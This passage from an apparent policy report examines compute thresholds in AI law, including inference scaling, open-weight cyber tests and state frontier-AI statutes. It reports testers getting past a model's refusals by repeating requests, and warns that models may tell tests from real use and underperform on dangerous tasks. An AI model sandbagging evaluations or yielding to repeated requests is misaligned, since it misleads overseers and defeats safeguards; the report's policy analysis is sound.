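A trained model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute on each one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential methods, such as reasoning step by step, from parallel ones, such as making many separate attempts.

Step-by-step reasoning helps because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation than it could if it answered immediately, and it can build on the steps it has already written.

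Repeated attempts help because a model that usually fails may sometimes succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would have a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts if its attempts were independent. The improvement is often smaller because a model tends to repeat the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognise the correct answer, which is easy for an attack on a computer, because it either works or doesn't, but much harder for a biological procedure, where each check could take weeks in a laboratory. Repeated attempts therefore seem likely to add more to cyber risk than to biological risk.

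More reasoning brings diminishing returns. Accuracy tends to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also derive this pattern from their theory. If ten times as much compute adds 10 percentage points, adding 20 points takes a hundred times as much. Training still matters. Earlier models' answers were often so poor that developers gained more by improving the model than by asking it to try again.

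Still, these amounts of compute are tiny compared with training. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters performs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to generate a token, excluding most of the attention calculations. Generating 100 million tokens would take about 7.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly 450,000 times less than V3's training. This cost matters to a company that serves millions of people, but not to a criminal who needs one success. Scher cites research in which language models developed working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) for about $24 each.

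*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rough estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can reduce the compute needed for each answer by about 90%. If this tradeoff also works in reverse, using ten times more compute per answer could make up for 10 to 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^25 or more, but probably only on some tasks and within a limited range.

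### Why the laws leave inference out

All three texts count only training compute and were drafted before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. At the time, inference compute seemed mainly to determine how many people could use a model rather than how capable it was.

Inference compute is also hard to account for in a law that classifies a model before release. A developer can plan its training run but doesn't know how long users will let the model reason, which may be a second for one problem and a day for another. Adding up all the inference compute wouldn't help, because the total would mostly measure the model's popularity. A weak chatbot with 100 million users could exceed 10^25 FLOP, while a dangerous model with one user could stay far below it.

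The compute a model may use on a single task might be a better measure. A regulator could specify an amount for safety tests, so that developers would have to show what their models can do when given a long time to reason. But somebody would have to choose that amount and raise it as inference got cheaper. Another proposal, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) attributes to Watson, would replace training compute with a weighted set of measures that covers other sources of capability.

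Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, check or restrict the use of models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. For example, cloud companies could check customers' identities and record what they run, as they could for training. But inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, often sent by other software. Checking each request would also intrude on users' privacy far more than recording a training run does.

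These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of them adequate against a state with advanced technical skills. He also based his ratings on evidence from commercial providers, so they provide little information about people who download a model and run it on their own machines. This gap is serious because many of the most capable models trained with relatively little compute are open-weight.

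### Open-weight models and cyberattacks in 2026

If dangerous capabilities spread below the threshold, they should soon appear in open-weight models, because most developers of these models have less compute than the leading American companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed public test of this, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The test compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

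AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

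The other tests required long attacks on simulated networks. In one, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months before it and wasn't among the leading cyber models even then. The open models therefore seem to lag further behind when carrying out a long plan, although AISI had fewer tests of this kind and considers the evidence weaker.

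Cost was no obstacle. A 100-million-token attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to prevent misuse either. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

The simulated networks in these tests had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

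AISI doesn't report how much compute went into training either model, so the results don't show whether the models are above or below 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro would be above that threshold if DeepSeek used more than about 2.6 times as much compute as it did for V3.2-Exp. A mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters would cross the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens of pre-training, nearly three times as many as V3 was trained on. The tests are good evidence that cyber capabilities spread quickly to models anyone can download, but weaker evidence that they spread to models below the threshold.

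The gap may also be wider for the newest capabilities. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match these two. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, later did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test. But it remained far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For capabilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

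### Can a threshold still buy time?

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this evidence and still defend the thresholds as an early warning. If a dangerous capability appears first in a model above the threshold, regulators can learn about it and prepare before cheaper models catch up. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for most of the leading models' performance, which gives this view some support. AISI similarly calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders.

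In cybersecurity, the warning gives software companies time to repair flaws. But four to seven months is short for anything that needs a new law or action by a slow public institution. It may not be enough for a hospital to replace old equipment that its maker no longer repairs. The warning also helps only if someone tests the large model promptly and tells the people who need to act.

A higher compute threshold gives a less reliable warning of new capabilities. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might miss the first model with a new capability as well as the later models that match it. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is less likely to miss the first model.

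Under the AI Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, the threshold also correctly excludes a model that only matches last year's leading models. But a capability dangerous enough to justify strict duties in one closed model is probably at least as dangerous a few months later in a model that anyone can download, unless defenders have used those months to prepare.

The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it may not notice the model until after its release. For a closed model, that may be early enough, because the provider can still add safeguards or withdraw it. For an open-weight model, a designation can place duties on the provider and affect later versions, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

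## Thresholds that catch too many models and how to update them

A threshold is over-inclusive when it catches models that don't pose the risk the law targets. A fixed compute threshold set near the level of the largest models tends to become over-inclusive because developers keep training larger ones. More and more ordinary models exceed 10^25 FLOP, although some capable models stay below it.

### How fast a fixed threshold ages

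Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Faster chips, longer training runs and larger numbers of chips contributed about equally over the period, but most of the recent growth has come from using more chips. If the leading models' compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a model that matched them when lawmakers set the threshold would have about a tenth of their compute 18 months later, and about a ninetieth after three years.

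The growth in models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP gives an idea of how quickly a fixed threshold can come to cover more models. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts two in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus 94 that probably exceeded that level.

A cost threshold goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, spending on large training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, more slowly than compute because each operation keeps getting cheaper. At that rate, spending rises tenfold in a little over two and a half years.

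### Models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP so far

At the end of 2022, no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, counts four such models at the end of 2023 and 24 at the end of 2024. By June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of the models.

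The list is approximate. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models and gives no figure for eight. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they are above it.

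Only two models on the list are above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning also counted two in April 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4, so their second model was probably GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25 in the June list, although other estimates are above 10^26.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's list still had 33 models. It does not include Grok 4, which was probably above both thresholds, judging by its estimated cost. There seems to be no comprehensive public count for the period since then.

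### Forecasts

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes into training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divide that among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. A major uncertainty is the share used by the largest single training run, which they vary between 5% and 50%. If one company uses half the available compute on one model, much less remains for other models of similar size.

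Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from spending on the largest computing cluster, then applies the historical pattern of model sizes to the projected number of notable models each year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
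| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | Over 100 |

The ranges in brackets contain 90% of Kumar and Manning's simulated results. The last figure in the Epoch AI column is a rough interpolation between Epoch AI's forecasts of 80 models by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 forecast ranges from 61 models, if spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, to 528, if that spending reaches about $1 trillion and more companies train models near the frontier.

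Both forecasts predict that each year will add more models than the last. They probably undercount models far below the frontier, because they rely on a database that includes only notable ones. Of at least 324 models that had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, only 156 qualified as notable.

Erben and colleagues give a much wider range, 25 to 2,007, for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. The low end was out of date before the study appeared in October 2025, since Epoch AI had already listed 33 such models in June. The high end is 17 times Kumar and Manning's upper figure for the end of 2026. A range this wide gives a regulator little help in deciding how many people to hire.

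The early evidence fits Kumar and Manning's forecast. By June 2025, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP had passed the bottom of their range for the end of the year. If the estimates for Grok 4 and Opus 4 are right, Grok 4 would bring the number above 10^26 to three, the bottom of the forecast range for that threshold. The forecasts for 2026 can't be tested without a newer count.

The number of models the AI Office has to supervise differs from all of these figures, because some developers don't offer their models in the EU and some have withdrawn older ones. Companies that substantially modify a model could add to the total. The models on the June 2025 list that were already on the EU market won't come under the full duties until August 2027, when they will be at least two years old.

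### Reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it

A fixed threshold misses more models with a given capability as training methods improve, which is a reason to lower it, but it also catches more models far behind the leading ones as the leading models use more compute, which is a reason to raise it. The next table starts from 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 and assumes that each year training efficiency improves threefold and frontier compute grows 4.5-fold.

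| Mid-year | Threshold needed to keep covering the same capability | Threshold needed to stay equally close to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

By 2027, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500. No single number can do both jobs.

Lowering the threshold would cover many more models. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data included four models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Erben and colleagues warn that a lower threshold could also cover old models, unless the law added a condition such as a development date.

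The AI Office's staff numbers are a reason to raise the EU threshold. Its safety team had 38 people in July 2026. If Kumar and Manning's central forecast is right, there will be about two models above the threshold per team member at the end of 2026 and more than four at the end of 2028. The work grows more slowly than the number of models, because a few companies train most of them and can reuse much of their safety documentation. But each new model may need its own tests.

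Erben and colleagues mention another reason to raise the threshold. Society may adapt to a capability, for example by using AI to defend against the attacks it enables, so that a once dangerous model no longer is.

### What the threshold is for

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the regulator's goal. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is the first that can break into well-protected networks. A regulator that mainly wants to discover new capabilities needs to examine this model and warn the people at risk. The regulator can then raise the threshold and examine the next, larger models.

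A regulator that wants every model with this ability to meet safety duties has to lower the threshold as the compute needed for the ability falls. If efficiency improves threefold a year, developers could match the model with 10^26 FLOP in 2027, 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029. A threshold of 10^25 would cover such models for about three years, while a threshold of 10^26 would cover them for only about a year.

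Erben and colleagues favour using the threshold to find the most advanced models. They would deal with the spread of older capabilities through other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort. This approach fits the AI Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities.

At the same rate of improvement, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in mid-2027 would perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024, which is more compute than any model had used by then. The "ordinary" models above a fixed threshold would therefore be far behind the leaders of 2027 but still stronger than the models lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

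### The proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This is their own advice, not the Commission's position.

On Epoch AI's June 2025 list, however, a threshold of 10^26 would have caught only Grok 3 and possibly Opus 4. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that the total number of models above that threshold will reach 24 at the end of 2026 and 47 a year later. The new threshold would therefore match the researchers' target only briefly, and the Commission would soon have to raise it again.

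A higher threshold could also miss leading models. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4, which was new in mid-2025, took only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues recognise that the threshold would stop working if developers mainly improved existing models through post-training that uses little compute, but they saw no sign of this. GPT-5, which relied more on post-training and came out two months before their study, suggests that the risk was more imminent than they thought.

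One reply to the worry that a higher threshold would miss some models is that the Commission can still designate a model below it. But raising the threshold tenfold would shift the burden of proof from the provider to the Commission for every model between the old threshold and the new one. These include Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, the only models on the list from a European company.

The case for raising the threshold is strongest if the AI Office would otherwise spend its time on routine checks of old models. Kumar and Manning suggest reducing that work another way, by keeping less risky models within the rules but giving their providers lighter duties.

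### Four ways to update the threshold

A regulator could set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. It could use the growth trend instead of a single run, cover a fixed number of top models, or review the threshold at regular intervals. The next table applies these rules to the 25 models on Epoch AI's June 2025 list that have compute estimates.

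| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Present EU threshold | 10^25 | 25, including two at almost exactly 10^25 |
| Proposed EU threshold | 10^26 | 2 |
| A tenth of the largest known run | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 |
| A tenth of the trend since GPT-4, at 4.5-fold growth a year | 6.2 × 10^25 | 3 |
| The ten largest models | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10 |
| The 20 largest models | 1.2 × 10^25 | 20 |
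| A review in January 2025 aimed at the top ten | 4.2 × 10^25 | 6 |

A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the number of new models it covers fairly stable. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models each year from 2025 to 2028 to be within a factor of ten of the largest one, although their 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. In their example, the regulator would fix the threshold for three months at a time so that developers would know whether it covered their models.

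This rule's weakness is that one model can move the threshold a long way. Before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest model on the list was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule would have set the threshold at a tenth of that, which is half the present EU threshold, and so covered all 18 earlier models with estimates. Grok 3 would then have raised the threshold ninefold, and only Gemini Ultra among those 18 would still have been covered.

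An error in one estimate matters just as much. If Grok 3 had used half as much compute as Epoch AI thinks, the rule would cover 13 models instead of six. Erben and colleagues also warn that companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold. They suggest basing it on the trend across leading models, which is harder for one company to influence. If that trend were 4.5-fold growth a year, the threshold would rise by about 13% a month, with no sudden jumps. But it would keep rising even if developers stopped training larger models, until someone corrected it.

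A rule that covers a fixed number of models gives the regulator a predictable workload. Epoch AI uses a similar rule in its research, defining "frontier models" as those in the top five by training compute when released. But a provider subject to such a law can't work out its rank without its competitors' figures, which are often secret. The eight models without compute estimates include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so even Epoch AI couldn't have produced a reliable top ten.

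Regular reviews let officials consider test results and efficiency as well as compute. The review in the table starts from the tenth-largest model known in January 2025, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and doubles that figure to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP to allow for six months of growth, as Erben and colleagues suggest. Over the next few months, developers announced seven models for which compute estimates exist, and five of them exceed the doubled figure.

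In their summary, Erben and colleagues recommend two reviews a year. Later in the study, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body, which could build expertise and react faster to a breakthrough. Continuous assessment would give developers less certainty, so the researchers suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of the threshold. Two changes a year would be hard to fit into the EU's procedure, because Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object to each one. It is unclear whether the Commission's power to amend the threshold lets it replace the number with a formula or a ranking.

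### What the Commission did in 2026

The Commission seems to have recognised the problem early in 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

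In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to exceed 10^25 FLOP in the following months, roughly in line with Kumar and Manning's central forecast of 32 new models in 2026.

By late November, the Commission had not publicly proposed a change. If the review leads to a higher threshold, the low priority given to the systemic-risk criteria could become a problem. The Commission would itself have to designate any dangerous model between the old and new thresholds, so it would rely on those criteria more often.

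## Other ways to decide which models or companies are covered

Training compute is only one of the things a law can measure. Bommasani and colleagues, the experts who advised Governor Newsom after the SB 1047 veto, sort possible thresholds into four groups: those based on the developer, such as its revenue or number of employees; on the cost of making the model, which includes compute; on how the model performs in tests; and on its impact after release, such as how many people use it.

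They compare these measures on three practical points: how early anyone knows the result, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Revenue does well on all three but is a poor indicator of danger. Test results are much closer to what lawmakers care about, but they aren't available until the model has been built.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the cost of training with the company's revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has four linked definitions:

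- A foundation model learns from a broad data set, has general output by design, and can be adapted to many different tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model or started to, and has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

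Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model, including its intended uses and any restrictions, by the time the model is released. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The framework covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

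SB 53's compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 did not clearly include them. But SB 53 has much the same gap as SB 1047 when two companies share the work of training a model. If neither company has used more than 10^26 operations itself, neither seems to be a frontier developer, even if the model's total exceeds that number.

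Revenue is a convenient second test because a company knows last year's figure before it plans a training run, and accountants usually check that figure. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by training the model in a small subsidiary.

But a company's revenue doesn't measure what it can build. Suppose a startup with no customers raises $2 billion from investors and spends about $417 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It would be a frontier developer but wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. An online retailer with $1 billion in sales would have to publish one if it trained the same model.

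California's legislature acknowledged in the Act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require another law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider how early a company can know whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues use the same three points. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

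### New York's RAISE Act, before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Under the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model counted as a frontier model if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, as under SB 1047, or if a developer distilled it from a model above those thresholds at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

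The distillation test addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, since a distilled model can gain much of a larger model's ability. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the test would have covered some models trained with less than 4% of the compute in the main threshold.

However, the duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A company that only distilled other companies' models, at $6 million each, would have had no duties until it had trained 17 models. In practice, the test would mostly have covered smaller models from companies that also trained very large ones.

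The governor signed this version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole article, adopts California's definitions almost word for word, and drops the cost and distillation tests.

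Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the new revenue test narrows the group of companies with the heaviest duties. The startup in the earlier example would have been a large developer under the original Act because of its $417 million training run, but under the amended Act it would not be one until its revenue passed $500 million.

The amendment weakened the law in other ways too. It removed a ban on large developers releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Only large frontier developers face these penalties, although smaller ones also have to report incidents.

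But large frontier developers must now file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and help pay for the office. A regulator that knows which companies the law covers doesn't have to wait for them to report each new model.

### Illinois and its audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

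The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or whether a model is dangerous.

| Law | Models covered | Companies with the heaviest duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
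| New York RAISE Act, as passed | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Signed in December 2025, replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

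Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers will offer their models in all three. A company that meets the strictest requirement on each point can use the same procedures everywhere.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal action has displaced any of the three laws. Congress can preempt state law, meaning override it by passing a statute, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there is still no comprehensive federal AI legislation.

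Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes other ways the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, an executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict. None of these measures is a statute, and no court has yet accepted the administration's theory.

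The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

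In November, Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month, which probably helps her version. Under it, Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal rules. In this debate, lawmakers disagree about who should regulate and how strictly, but hardly at all about using 10^26 operations to decide which developers to regulate.

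### Regulating companies instead of models

Under the state laws, a company's characteristics matter only after its model has passed a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating mainly the company. A developer would be covered because of something like its yearly spending on AI research and development, regardless of how much compute it used for any one model.

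One of their two main reasons is that a threshold tied to one model's training goes out of date when developers find other ways to improve their models. The other is that many risks come from what a company does as a whole, such as how well it protects its research from theft and how it uses its most capable models internally before the public hears of them.

GPT-5 is evidence for the first reason. It probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's research budget had grown. A test based on the company's spending would have reflected that growth.

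The state laws can exempt a large developer's more capable model from some duties because they also apply a compute threshold to each model. Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then uses better methods to train a more capable one with 6 × 10^25. The company is still a large frontier developer, but the second model isn't a frontier model, so California doesn't require a transparency report for it. If the duties depended only on the company, they would apply to both models.

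Bank regulation already depends partly on company size. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which the Federal Reserve supervises more closely because their failure could damage the whole financial system. But a bank's size is much of the reason its failure would be harmful, whereas a small AI company could in principle release a model as dangerous as a large company's.

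For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues consider general measures of company size a poor basis for AI rules. They cite DeepSeek as a small company that developed highly influential models, and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as number of employees. A huge company in another industry, they say, could be covered merely for experimenting with AI.

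The second objection is weak against the state laws, because they cover a retailer or a car maker only if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is also weaker against a test of AI spending than against a test of total revenue. The objection about small developers is harder to answer, because a spending test low enough to include every company that could build a dangerous model would also include many that will never build one.

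A spending test is also harder to check. Companies routinely report their revenue, but someone would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary or a shared data centre counts as AI research. A company could also move some of the work to a partner. The state laws avoid most of these accounting problems by using revenue, although it is a less relevant measure.

### Measured capability as a legal test

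Testing what a model can do is the most direct alternative to a compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues compare it to the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. A laboratory can measure the lead, so the law doesn't need a proxy such as the type of paint. A comparable AI rule might apply to any model that finds a certain share of the software flaws in a standard test.

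There is no agreed way to measure dangerous abilities in AI, but Bommasani and colleagues think a threshold based on tests of those abilities is promising for preventing misuse. They suggest that governments build on the work of the American and British AI safety institutes and on companies' own safety frameworks. They also want outside auditors to apply the same standards to every company.

A law can judge a model's capability relative to other models or against an absolute standard. The EU uses a relative standard, under which a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its general capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A test for a particular danger, such as the ability to break into networks, is absolute, so a model can meet it without being among the best. In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published separate outside studies on the two subjects.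 *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* covers the relative standard, and *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* covers the risks themselves.

President Trump's 2026 order on classified cyber tests uses an absolute test to decide which models it covers. The state laws instead use compute and revenue to decide which companies must set their own capability thresholds. A large frontier developer's safety framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify a model that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses those thresholds. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels for cyber capabilities are examples of such thresholds.

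This arrangement uses the developers' expertise and makes their promises enforceable. New York can fine a large frontier developer that doesn't follow its own framework. But a company that sets strict thresholds takes on more work and more legal risk than one that sets lax thresholds. A company can also relax a threshold later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

#### Saturated benchmarks

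A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so it can no longer distinguish them. Under the formula from Mertens and colleagues, ten times as much compute would raise a 95% score only to 97.7%. If 2% of the questions have faulty answer keys, much of that difference disappears.

A regulator that uses a saturated benchmark to find models that match the leaders will include too many, because a mediocre model can score within a few points of the best. When a saturated benchmark is meant to detect a particular danger, a high score no longer shows how far beyond the danger level a model is. METR had this second problem with Claude Mythos Preview.

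A regulator therefore has to keep replacing its tests. It also has to keep some questions secret, or developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. But the more it keeps secret, the harder it is for a developer to predict whether the law will cover its next model.

#### Results that come only after training

Bommasani and colleagues point out that some duties make no sense if they begin only when test results are available. A developer can't follow special rules for choosing training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied.

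A model can also be stolen or used internally before the final tests. A developer can reduce the delay by testing unfinished versions during training, and a law could require this. But the law would then need another way to decide which training runs need these tests, and the obvious candidate is compute.

The delay matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

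#### Models that behave differently when tested

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. In a test, a model might behave more safely, or do worse at a dangerous task, than it would for a real user. Developers can also miss an ability because they don't give the model the right tools or enough time to reason.

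These errors have worse consequences when the test decides whether the law applies. If a model is above the compute threshold but underperforms in a test, its developer still has to protect it and report incidents, whereas a law that relied only on the test would exempt the developer from every requirement. A safer rule would let test results add a model to the regulated group but require much stronger evidence to remove one.

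Self-assessment makes this problem worse. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them, and warn that such a rule can lead to widespread non-compliance. Outsiders with access to a model can at least repeat a capability test, but they can rarely check a developer's compute figure directly.

### Reach

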